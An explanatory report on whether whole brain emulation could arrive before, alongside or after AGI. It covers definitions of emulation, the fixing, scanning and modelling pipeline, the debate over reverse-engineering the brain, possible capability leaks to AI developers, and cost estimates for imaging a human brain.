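# Could whole brain emulation arrive before or alongside AGI if AI speeds up the research?

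## What brain emulation is and what counts as arriving before AGI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would preserve a brain chemically, image it finely enough to see the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), and use the images to build a program that works the way the brain did and therefore behaves the same way. Schons (2025) judges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically, not even for a worm with 300 neurons.

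Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level or better. Unlike with brain emulation, its builders can use any method that works. Today's large language models, for instance, learn from text and don't copy any brain's wiring.

People used to pay little attention to whether emulation could arrive before AGI or at about the same time. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records that earlier discussions generally assumed emulation was a long way off and AGI's timing was very uncertain. Then many people began to expect AGI sooner, and some asked whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation too. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who co-chaired the workshop, titled his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?"

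Better AI shortens some of the work of emulation and also brings AGI nearer, so the order of arrival depends on which effect is larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes emulation as a route that has its own bottlenecks and does not depend on advances in machine learning. The bottlenecks are different, but the independence seems overstated, because the software that now traces neurons through brain images uses machine learning.

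### Emulation and simulation

The usual division of the work into steps comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The steps are scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running that model with a simulated body and environment. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to develop the methods on small pieces of tissue until they had an automated pipeline, and then to apply it to larger and larger brains, from worms and insects through mice to humans. They argued that researchers would need to understand how the brain's parts behave, but not how the whole brain produces thought. This assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, the finer workings underneath stop making a difference to what the brain does. Most workshop participants guessed that this level lies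 somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each neuron's compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

They also defined the difference between emulation and simulation mathematically. If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, I is its inputs, and f is the rule that turns one state into the next, then x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The brain's output is a function g of its state. A model has its own state, update rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the internal causes are the same, not because G was chosen to make them match.

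No model could meet this standard exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the original and the copy diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this test, the emulation may behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved.

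*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the person's writing style and repeat their opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds so little information that very many different brain states could have produced it, so no amount of training on it can identify the right one.

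A convincing imitation of a person therefore doesn't count as an emulation, however early it comes. A model doesn't count just because it is as large as a human brain, either. Schons reports that researchers have run a basic model of that size on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. But the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, so the model's wiring cannot have come from a scan of a whole human brain.

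The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists five minimum requirements for a whole brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons and be constrained by an accurate connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses. It must also distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a single point that fires, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. "Whole brain" means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume (an earlier version of the survey set the figure at 90% of neurons). A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and researchers must separately measure how faithfully it matches the animal.

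### Whose brain, and whether it can learn

The timing also depends a good deal on whether the goal is a generic emulation, which behaves like a typical brain of its species, or a personal emulation, which reproduces a particular individual. Sandberg and Bostrom place these at adjacent levels on a scale of success. A generic emulation must show the full range of behaviour typical of the species, including the capacity to learn. A personal emulation must resemble the original brain more than any other and keep most of that individual's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation.

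The other distinction concerns plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo written with help from an AI model, sorts these changes by how long they take. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over fractions of a second to seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones, which alters the connectome. Most demonstrations so far leave out all or nearly all of these changes and keep synapses fixed at their starting values. The memo predicts that such a model would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A person emulated this way might remember their childhood but not a conversation from an hour ago.

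Published standards differ on whether a frozen model counts as an emulation. It can meet the five minimum requirements, which don't include plasticity, but it fails Sandberg and Bostrom's test for a generic emulation, which has to learn. Schons sets a still higher bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, requiring the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting systems of chemical signals, and a virtual body. Two people could therefore agree on every fact of neuroscience and still disagree about whether a working program meant that emulation had arrived.

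### The research cycle

Brain emulation has five steps: fixing, scanning, interpreting, modelling and testing. Where they can, researchers first record the living brain's activity, because fixing stops that activity. They later use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and to test the model.

Fixing a brain means using chemicals to lock its structure in place so that the tissue survives the next steps. For electron microscopy, technicians then cut the tissue into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, they instead swell it in a gel until light microscopes can resolve the synapses. If a test later shows that the chemicals distorted the tissue or washed out an important molecule, researchers need a new protocol and another brain.

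Scanning turns the fixed tissue into images. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in great detail but reveal very little about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine its strength. Expansion microscopy can keep molecular labels in place. If a test fails, researchers may find that they imaged the tissue too coarsely or chose the wrong labels, in which case they again need a new brain.

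Interpreting turns the images into a connectome, ideally including the type of each cell and the properties of each synapse. Software aligns millions of image tiles and follows each neuron from one to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, and human proofreaders find and correct these mistakes. If an error arises at this stage, researchers can retrace the neurons from the stored images.

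Modelling combines the connectome with any available recordings to produce a runnable program. Modellers choose how much detail to give each neuron, from a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold to a branching structure with separate ion channels. They also choose whether synapses stay fixed or follow a learning rule. Where no recordings exist, they have to infer the parameters from structure alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this leaves many parameters unconstrained. Faults in the model are the easiest kind to repair because modellers can fix them entirely on a computer.

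Researchers test an emulation by checking its predictions against recordings of the animal that weren't used to build it, then putting it in a virtual or robotic body and comparing its behavior with the animal's. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, which uses "simulation" for roughly what emulation means here, adds two requirements for a worm: the model should respond to touch and light as the real worm would, and it should keep behaving like a worm without accumulating errors. To test a personal emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom propose training a snail or insect, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation remembers the training.

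A failed test does not show which step went wrong. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about researcher David Dalrymple's plan for fast human emulation, Sandberg says he would look for the fault first in the simulator, then in the scan, then in the biological data. If all of them held up, he would have to suppose that the team had failed to measure something that matters. That would be the most expensive fault to correct, because the team would have to go back to fixing and scanning brain tissue.

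Scanning a brain at the level of synapses destroys it, so any repeat scan has to use a different brain. Methods that spare a living brain are far too coarse or too shallow. According to the LessWrong memo, resolving synapses requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. Functional magnetic resonance imaging reaches about 100 micrometres, several thousand times coarser, and two-photon microscopy reaches about one micrometre but sees only a millimetre deep. For a generic emulation, another member of the species can supply what the first scan missed. A personal emulation has only one brain to scan, so any missed measurement is lost for good. Anyone attempting one would want the whole process to have succeeded on other brains first.

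### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

The animals on which researchers practise differ enormously in size. These are the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give, with the ratios worked out from them:

| Organism | Neurons | Volume | Neurons compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | – |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | about 500 times |
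| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 500 times |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | about 1,200 times |

The larva of the zebrafish, another favourite of the field, sits close to the fly, with about 100,000 neurons.

Neuron counts understate the difficulty of scaling up because a microscope has to image the brain's whole volume. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but some 10,000 times the volume. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly brain and around 30 million times the volume. A method that works well on a fly brain may fall far short for a mouse brain, and going from mouse to human would then require an even larger increase in neurons than going from fly to mouse.

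### Before, alongside or later

A working emulation of a human brain would itself be a general intelligence in software, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists emulation among the routes to AGI. If emulations count as AGI, the first human emulation could never come before AGI, so AGI here means a system that its developers built without copying a brain. Its arrival date will still be uncertain because forecasters use different tests for AGI, which could be met years apart.

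That blur is one reason to use three broad categories. Emulation comes before AGI if it precedes AGI by more than about two years, alongside AGI if the two arrive within about two years of each other in either order, and later if it follows AGI by more than about two years. "Alongside" therefore includes the case in which AGI arrives first and then helps to finish the emulation quickly. That case is very different from human researchers completing an emulation on their own, although the timing could be much the same.

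In this report, whole brain emulation arrives when someone first produces a working emulation, even if it is expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom also set out to estimate when someone would first achieve emulation, rather than when the technology would mature. Under their definition, an emulation does not have to run at the same speed as the original brain.

In this report, "emulation" means emulation of a human brain unless an animal is named. Whether emulation arrives before AGI can depend on the kind of emulation. Muir (2026) writes in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, that researchers could reproduce a small animal's brain function within several years and that human emulation might come in our lifetime. An emulation of a generic fly that cannot learn could plausibly arrive well before AGI, even if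 a human emulation that can learn and has a particular person's memories arrives long after AGI.

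## Does emulation need general AI, or produce it first?

Emulation can only arrive before AGI if people can build one without an AGI to help them. The usual argument that they can goes like this:

1. To copy a system, researchers need to know its parts and how those parts interact. They don't need to know how the whole produces thought.
2. Learning about the parts and building the copy is a series of bounded technical tasks, such as slicing tissue, tracing neurons through images and fitting a model to a type of cell.
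3. Narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of job, can do bounded technical tasks or help people do them.
4. So brain emulation does not require AGI.

The first premise comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote that, for emulation, "we do not need to understand the whole system". They thought it would be enough to have a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that take it from one moment to the next. On their view, researchers could know the exact layout of a piece of cortex and how it responds to signals without knowing why it has that layout. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also assumes that emulation can come before understanding, since it presents emulations as a scientific instrument for finding out how brains compute.

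Software emulators show that this can work. A programmer writing an emulator for an old games console has to reproduce its processor and memory, but doesn't have to know how any particular game works. The comparison makes brain emulation look easier than it is, though, because the console's designers knew what each part of the chip did, and no one has an equivalent description of a neuron.

Economist Robin Hanson argues in his book *Age of Em* that neurons should be manageable anyway. Byrnes (2023) quotes his argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* before disagreeing with it. Hanson reasons that brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry the signals should be largely isolated from the rest of the cell's activity. Artificial ears and eyes already work because of this isolation. Cells are also small and have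 limited complexity, so scientists should eventually be able to emulate the signal processing in each one. Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, they could then emulate the whole brain at a proportionally larger cost. But Hanson says only that scientists will understand brain cells this well "within a millennium at the most", so his argument is consistent with AGI arriving centuries earlier.

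The claim that every step is a bounded task is open to doubt. Tracing a neuron through a stack of images is bounded, because there is a right answer and a proofreader can check it, but finding out why a finished model behaves incorrectly is much more open-ended. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* claims that working out how neurons behave and change over time will take AI that is close to AGI. The memo gives little argument for that threshold, and the experiments it describes seem bounded. Each involves growing a neuron of a known type, stimulating it, chemically fixing it, and reading out its molecular state. The memo puts the cost of a million such measurements at about $100 million but leaves open whether a million would be enough. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

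### The reverse-engineering objection

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what the brain's circuits are for, wrote his post in reply to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan. He compares two routes to emulation, both of which begin with a human connectome and as much other data as possible.

On the copying route, researchers then measure how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs. The finished program is an enormous list of neurons, with each one's properties, its connections to other neurons and the kinds of synapse involved. On the route Byrnes favours, researchers reverse-engineer the brain, working out what its circuits do and how. The program then looks like unusually complicated machine learning code, with learning algorithms that a person can read. The scan supplies the stored values that make up one individual's memories and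 beliefs. Understanding the circuits also lets researchers notice if the scan missed something essential, so they can go back and measure it.

Byrnes thinks the copying route fails because nobody could debug the result. He writes that until the simulation reproduces the brain's behaviour, researchers have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it".

One of his examples is breastfeeding. When young animals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which triggers the release of milk. A programmer who wanted only this effect could write a rule that produces a pulse every few minutes during suckling. Neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others took decades to get the pulses to emerge from a model of the individual cells. No synapses or electrical junctions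 linked the cells, so the wiring could not explain how they fired in sync. Byrnes believes that a 2008 model was the first to reproduce the bursts. The cells in that model communicate in a way that a connectome would not have revealed. They release oxytocin and a second type of chemical from their dendrites (the branches that normally receive signals), and some of the signalling happens by diffusion through the surrounding tissue.

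Another example is conditioned taste aversion. An animal that eats something unfamiliar and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future. The aversion doesn't form if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that seems to explain this. In neurons of the insular cortex, an unfamiliar taste starts two molecular processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after three hours and the other after eight. If a lab studying these neurons assumed that only the last few seconds of input matter, it would see the same input produce different responses for no apparent reason. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the lab would have left a variable out of the state x(t), and no update rule f would fit the data until the lab included it.

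Few people would mind if an emulated scientist couldn't acquire taste aversions. But Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes matter for ordinary thinking, since an idea seems easier to recall if you last thought of it three hours ago rather than yesterday. This is a guess, and he couldn't find a paper he vaguely remembered on the subject.

These examples are convincing evidence that a connectome leaves out mechanisms that affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that researchers have to understand what those mechanisms are for. Leng's group needed a target for their model, and observing the bursts gave them one. Byrnes assumes that a copying project would not know the high-level behaviour it was trying to reproduce, but a team that records an animal before preserving its brain knows a good deal about that behaviour and can adjust the model until it matches. Byrnes's objection is much stronger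 for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that, for physical and ethical reasons, it will probably never be possible to record single cells across a human brain. A team working on a human brain would therefore mostly have outward behaviour to compare with, and a fault in the model's speech, for example, would give little indication of which of its 86 billion neurons were wrong.

Byrnes also questions whether copying is the smaller job. He suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit, whereas people tend to assume that it builds many kinds of circuit from a few kinds of component, which would make the components easier to characterise. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons rather than the usual two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. He puts the number of distinct circuits at no more than hundreds to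 low thousands, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the whole brain and body. The same limit presumably applies to the components, so copying the brain would mean characterising a long but finite list of them.

The two sides can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, as they do with the lobster. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom named a small network in the lobster's nervous system as one of the few for which models were not far simpler than the real thing. Byrnes quotes a passage from *The Idea of the Brain*, which he says he hasn't checked, stating that decades of work on the network's thirty or so neurons still haven't fully explained how it functions. He makes a similar point about the worm, though he concedes that Dalrymple knows the worm research firsthand and is still hopeful about human emulation.

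Randal Koene, founder of the non-profit foundation Carboncopies (MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, 2014), has moved some way towards Byrnes's position. He told the podcast *Brain Inspired* that he used to emphasise how little of the brain one would need to understand, and that he now finds this "a bit naïve". He says that to test whether a model works like a human hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, researchers need to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. Only then can they ask whether it is a particular person's hippocampus. He still thinks they can emulate someone without understanding everything about that individual.

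Koene's point doesn't by itself imply that AGI comes first. A mechanic can tell whether an engine runs properly without being able to design one, and researchers might similarly learn enough about the hippocampus to test a model of it without learning enough to invent a new kind of AI. Byrnes's argument also depends on the claim that knowledge of the brain becomes useful for AGI before it is sufficient for emulation. This seems plausible because AGI developers who work out how the cortex learns can write that algorithm and design the rest themselves, while the emulation team still has to reproduce the hormones, drives and memories.

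Byrnes adds that people could easily modify an emulation they understood. They might train a version with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace its innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. He therefore expects that even if emulations came first, other brain-like AGI would follow within a couple of years at most. He would much prefer an emulation that nobody understood, because random changes would mostly break it, but he doesn't believe anyone can make one.

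### Partial emulations and AI capabilities

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong essay, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It predicts that researchers will make gradual progress on all of an emulation's components, some of which are much harder to get right than others. Well before a full emulation works, they will have partial emulations, or the tools to make them. Here, a partial emulation is anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, which could be as little as a very accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers could then enlarge such a component and train it. Their job is easier than the emulation team's because their system doesn't have to work the way a human brain does. In the comments, the author gives the example of a team that emulates a mouse and moves on to larger brains, while someone else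 multiplies the mouse's cortex and trains the result.

The essay also considers ways to prevent this leak. A team could emulate only the fast electrical activity and leave out learning, but the result would be a person who functions for about a minute, which the author considers roughly as useful as a current language model. Or the team could work in secret until the emulation was complete, but the author thinks such a long and complicated project is very unlikely to stay secret. Some companies also want the components for their own sake. According to the essay, the company Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists speaks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

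Using machine learning to avoid the hard neuroscience may make the leak worse. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had been in a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at an emulation workshop, suggests recording real mice with cameras and sensors and training a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. This would answer Byrnes's objection by making reverse engineering unnecessary. But matching the mouse's behaviour guarantees only a simulation, and the net-harm essay warns that a human version might be convincing for 30 seconds and then drift as its non-human learning rules took over. The developers would by then have a capable learning system that only partly worked like a brain.

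The argument applies only to projects that succeed. The author, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, is confident that any project that produced a human emulation would have produced dangerous AI capabilities some time earlier, but is much less confident about which kinds of research would produce them. The essay also doesn't establish how much earlier. If a team went from a useful partial emulation to a complete one in a few months, the complete emulation could still arrive before AGI, because AI developers would also need time to exploit what they had taken from the partial one. They would have plenty of time if that step took ten years.

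Byrnes agrees with the net-harm essay about projects that aim at full emulation, but makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of neural connections. In the essay's comments, he argues that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that finding out how it works is what would speed up AGI. A connectome records what an animal has already learned, so it reveals little about how the animal learns. Researchers have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and Byrnes doubts that a complete map would add much to them.

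Byrnes expects connectomics to be far more informative about what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain that contains the core of our innate drives. He says it consists of a few thousand idiosyncratic groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries. He wants it to go faster because he thinks knowing how the brain produces compassion, for example, could help people build AI with good motives. The essay's author replies that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

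If Byrnes is right about connectomes, the order in which researchers do the work affects whether emulation or AGI arrives first. Funders could pay for scanning and mapping first, which would do little to hasten AGI, and leave the study of learning rules until later. Both routes to emulation need the map, and Byrnes considers it the slow and expensive part. But an emulation that learns will eventually need the learning rules too, so this would only delay the spread of findings that help people build AGI.

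### How much the leak would speed up AGI

One reply is that AI companies don't need the help, because language models have advanced very quickly with hardly any input from neuroscience. A commenter on the net-harm essay calls the leak "mostly moot" for this reason. The commenter adds that AI researchers can already inspect every activation inside a language model and still don't understand its algorithms, so a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain might not teach them much either.

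The author answers that people want emulations because they expect a human brain to have some decisive ability that AI systems still lack. If they are right, an emulation project must at some point put that ability into a computer, where others can copy it. Otherwise, there is much less reason to pursue the project.

This exchange is about whether emulation research is wise, but it also matters for timing. If current AI methods lead to AGI without any help from brain research, the leak is irrelevant, and emulation has to be developed faster than AGI to arrive first. If current methods stall because something is missing, emulation has more time, but the brain is an obvious place to look for the missing ingredient. A leak could therefore do the most to speed up AGI in the situation where emulation would otherwise have its best chance. Byrnes's objection carries more weight in this second case,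 and he wrote in 2023 that he didn't expect language models to scale to AGI.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to put a number on the effect. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation has two inputs: F₁, the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and S, the amount the world spends each year on neuroscience that is relevant to computation. If AGI is T years away, neuroscience as a whole brings it forward by roughly F₁ × T years. The investment makes up $100 million/(S × T) of all relevant spending over that time. When you multiply the two, T cancels out:

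acceleration in years ≈ F₁ × ($100 million / S)

To estimate F₁, the memo sorts 20 advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Two have a strong connection: the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and the convolutional networks of 1989, which are good at recognising images. Five have a weak connection, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have none. The memo also argues that AI research and development costs $100–200 billion a year and relevant neuroscience only a few billion, so if neuroscience were contributing much more than its share of the spending, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding it. The memo's estimate of F₁ has an average of 3%, with 0% as the single most likely value.

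It puts annual spending, S, at $1–2 billion, so the $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The arithmetic is rough. The memo's author says an AI model mostly wrote the appendix containing it, and the figures for neuroscience funding elsewhere in the memo range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion. Using those figures would only move the central answer to between a quarter of a day and about two days.

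A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the future will resemble the past. The net-harm essay says AI has borrowed so little from neuroscience because neuroscience hasn't yet produced much worth borrowing. Someone who believes this would expect F₁ to rise sharply as emulation research succeeds. The memo does include a 20% chance per decade of a breakthrough that saves five years, which averages one year per decade and accounts for the 10% in its high estimate. But it still assumes that a dollar of emulation research is no more likely to produce the breakthrough than a dollar of any other relevant neuroscience, even though emulating a brain that learns requires copying its learning machinery.

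The average gain of 0.8 days also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Every such investment might save a few hours of work, or one in about 2,300 might bring AGI forward by five years while the rest do nothing. And $100 million is far less than a human emulation would cost, since the memo's estimate for scanning one human brain is a billion dollars or more. So the 0.8-day estimate is a reasonable guide to what a modest grant would do today, but it doesn't refute the net-harm essay, which is about projects that get most of the way to an emulation.

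### Possible without AGI, but not necessarily first

None of these objections shows that emulation requires AGI. Even if Byrnes is right that researchers have to reverse-engineer the brain, people with good tools might manage it, as Leng and others eventually did for the oxytocin neurons. Byrnes also argues that copying without understanding would need an impractical amount of computing power. He compares it to simulating a chip transistor by transistor, which he says is too slow to run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time on today's fastest computer. An emulation could be slow and still meet the definition used here, though it would be harder to test.

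But a project can be possible without AGI and still take longer than AGI. One commenter on Byrnes's post sorts technologies by whether they are easier than AGI, and would leave the harder ones for AGI to invent. The independence argument doesn't establish which group emulation belongs to, because it doesn't compare the difficulty of emulation and AGI. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a very simple comparison: emulation looks far off, while AI might be far off or near, so emulation has only a small chance of coming first. Byrnes wouldn't call it hopeless, but he is pessimistic even if emulation gets moonshot-scale funding.

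How pessimistic to be depends on empirical questions about brains. One is how many mechanisms like the oxytocin cells' signalling are still undiscovered, and whether leaving them out would ruin an emulation or only make it slightly odd. Another is how far recordings can substitute for understanding. Researchers could investigate these questions in small animals. If a fly or fish model behaved correctly across many situations before anyone knew what most of its circuits were for, Byrnes's objection would look much weaker. If every such model failed until someone worked out the purpose of each circuit, he would probably be right about humans too.

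## Fixing and scanning a brain: estimates of the physical work

Researchers have to scan a brain before they can copy or reverse-engineer it, and much of that work is physical. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Its thinnest axons (the fibres that carry signals away from neurons) are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them and see the synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a scan of a human brain at 20 nanometres would contain 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels. A map of Earth's whole surface with one pixel per square millimetre would have about three times as many pixels.

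Estimates of the scanning work usually divide the volume of tissue by the speed of one microscope. The result is in microscope-years, and one microscope-year is the imaging that one microscope does in a year of continuous running. A job of 100,000 microscope-years would take 10,000 microscopes ten years.

### What each method sees and misses

An electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the tissue or scatter off it. In the transmission version, a machine cuts the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope images them one at a time. In the scanning version, the microscope often images the surface of a block, then a diamond knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next surface. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium to make the membranes stand out. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain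 mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that every complete brain connectome up to then had come from electron microscopy.

In the images, different receptors (the proteins that respond to chemical signals at a synapse) look the same. Gap junctions, which connect cells electrically and are only about two nanometres wide, are also hard to map this way. Lost or damaged sections can interrupt the tracing of an axon, because a millimetre of axon sampled every 20 nanometres passes through 50,000 images.

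Ordinary light microscopes can't separate features closer together than about 250 nanometres sideways or 550 nanometres in depth. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians infuse fixed tissue with a gel, loosen the proteins so that the tissue can stretch, and add water. The gel swells and pulls everything apart evenly. If it swells sixteenfold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart sideways end up 320 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them.

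Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025, with a method called LICONN, that this works well enough for tracing neurons. They labelled nearly all the proteins in a piece of mouse cortex with fluorescent dye, expanded it about sixteenfold, and imaged it on a standard confocal microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues put the resolution at roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and rate the tracing about as accurate as with the best electron microscopy. The same images can include labels for particular proteins, which Tavakoli's group used to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions in astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell.

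The disadvantage is that volume grows with the cube of the expansion, so tissue that swells sixteenfold in each direction takes up 4,096 times the space. Collins and colleagues note that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up, and in 2024 there was no proper method for cutting large brains into blocks before or after expansion. The gel can also stretch unevenly or tear.

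X-ray imaging avoids most of the cutting because X-rays can pass through centimetres of soft tissue. The extremely bright X-rays it needs come from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Researchers rotate the sample in the beam and compute a three-dimensional image from many views, much as a hospital CT scanner does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one slow form of the technique has resolved individual synapses in frozen tissue embedded in a radiation-resistant resin. The fast form usually has voxels about 300 nanometres across, which is far too coarse for a connectome.

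The obvious remedy is to expand the tissue first. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (Collins, 2026) reports what seems to be the first X-ray image of any biological feature in expanded tissue. A contractor expanded mouse cortex 18-fold and deposited gold in it to absorb X-rays, after which the tissue shrank to about eight times its original width. A laboratory X-ray microscope then showed the cell bodies, enlarged from 10 micrometres across to 80, but only as gaps in the staining. It did not show axons or dendrites, because the gold had settled in the wrong places.

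A synchrotron's beam is much stronger and would destroy a gel like this one, so Collins expects to have to freeze the samples, and warns that gold might worsen the heat damage. Expansion X-ray microscopy is at a very early stage, though some of the most attractive estimates for a human brain depend on it.

### Dalrymple's $120 billion

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple works out the cost of scanning a human brain with expansion and light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of tissue at a time:

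1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Expanding it elevenfold in each direction multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
3. One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres of expanded tissue per second, or 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres.
4. Dividing 1.9 by 10⁻¹⁴ gives 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of imaging, or about 6 million microscope-years.
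5. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 600,000 microscopes.
6. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

The total leaves out research and running costs. Dalrymple compares it with a separate estimate for electron microscopy, which would take a single $1 million instrument 600,000 years. Finishing in six years would require 100,000 instruments, at a cost of $100 billion, so the two methods would cost about the same.

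The third line is the least secure. LICONN's confocal microscope covered expanded tissue about 17 times as fast as Dalrymple assumed, though it wasn't built for speed. LICONN also expands the tissue more, so there is more to image, but it would still need only about a sixth as many microscope-years.

The price could also be much too high. Sandberg points out in the dialogue that goods tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and supposes that the cost falls by 20% each time the number built doubles. Going from one microscope to 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, by which point each new one costs 1.4% of the original price. If the first microscope cost $200,000, the whole fleet would cost about $2.4 billion. But manufacturers have already made many such microscopes, so some of those savings have already happened. If they had built 1,000 by the time the price was $200,000, the fleet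 would cost about $22 billion.

### From 900,000 microscope-years to 16,000

The 2026 LessWrong memo bases its estimate on LICONN's measured imaging speed. Tavakoli's group imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours, so a microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. At that rate, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. This is close to the estimate by Collins and colleagues, who worked from an earlier version of the LICONN paper and got 6,842 hours per cubic millimetre, or about 940,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

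The memo's next estimate replaces the confocal microscope with ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope from the Allen Institute. ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times as many as the 17 million that LICONN's confocal microscope recorded. This reduces the work from 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. At $175,000 to $250,000 per microscope, buying enough to finish in a year would cost roughly $3–4 billion.

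Both speeds match the figures in Zanichelli and colleagues, but dividing one by the other assumes that ExA-SPIM could match LICONN's resolution without slowing down. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because it images a large area at low magnification. Collins and colleagues put its voxels at 1,000 nanometres wide and 2,500 deep at best. Even with 24-fold expansion, these correspond to about 42 and 104 nanometres in the original tissue, which they consider probably too coarse for a connectome. Matching LICONN's voxels would require about 100-fold expansion, whereas the strongest protocols that Zanichelli and colleagues mention reach 40-fold "and beyond". A new lens under development should help, but the 56-fold gain is an engineering target that nobody has demonstrated.

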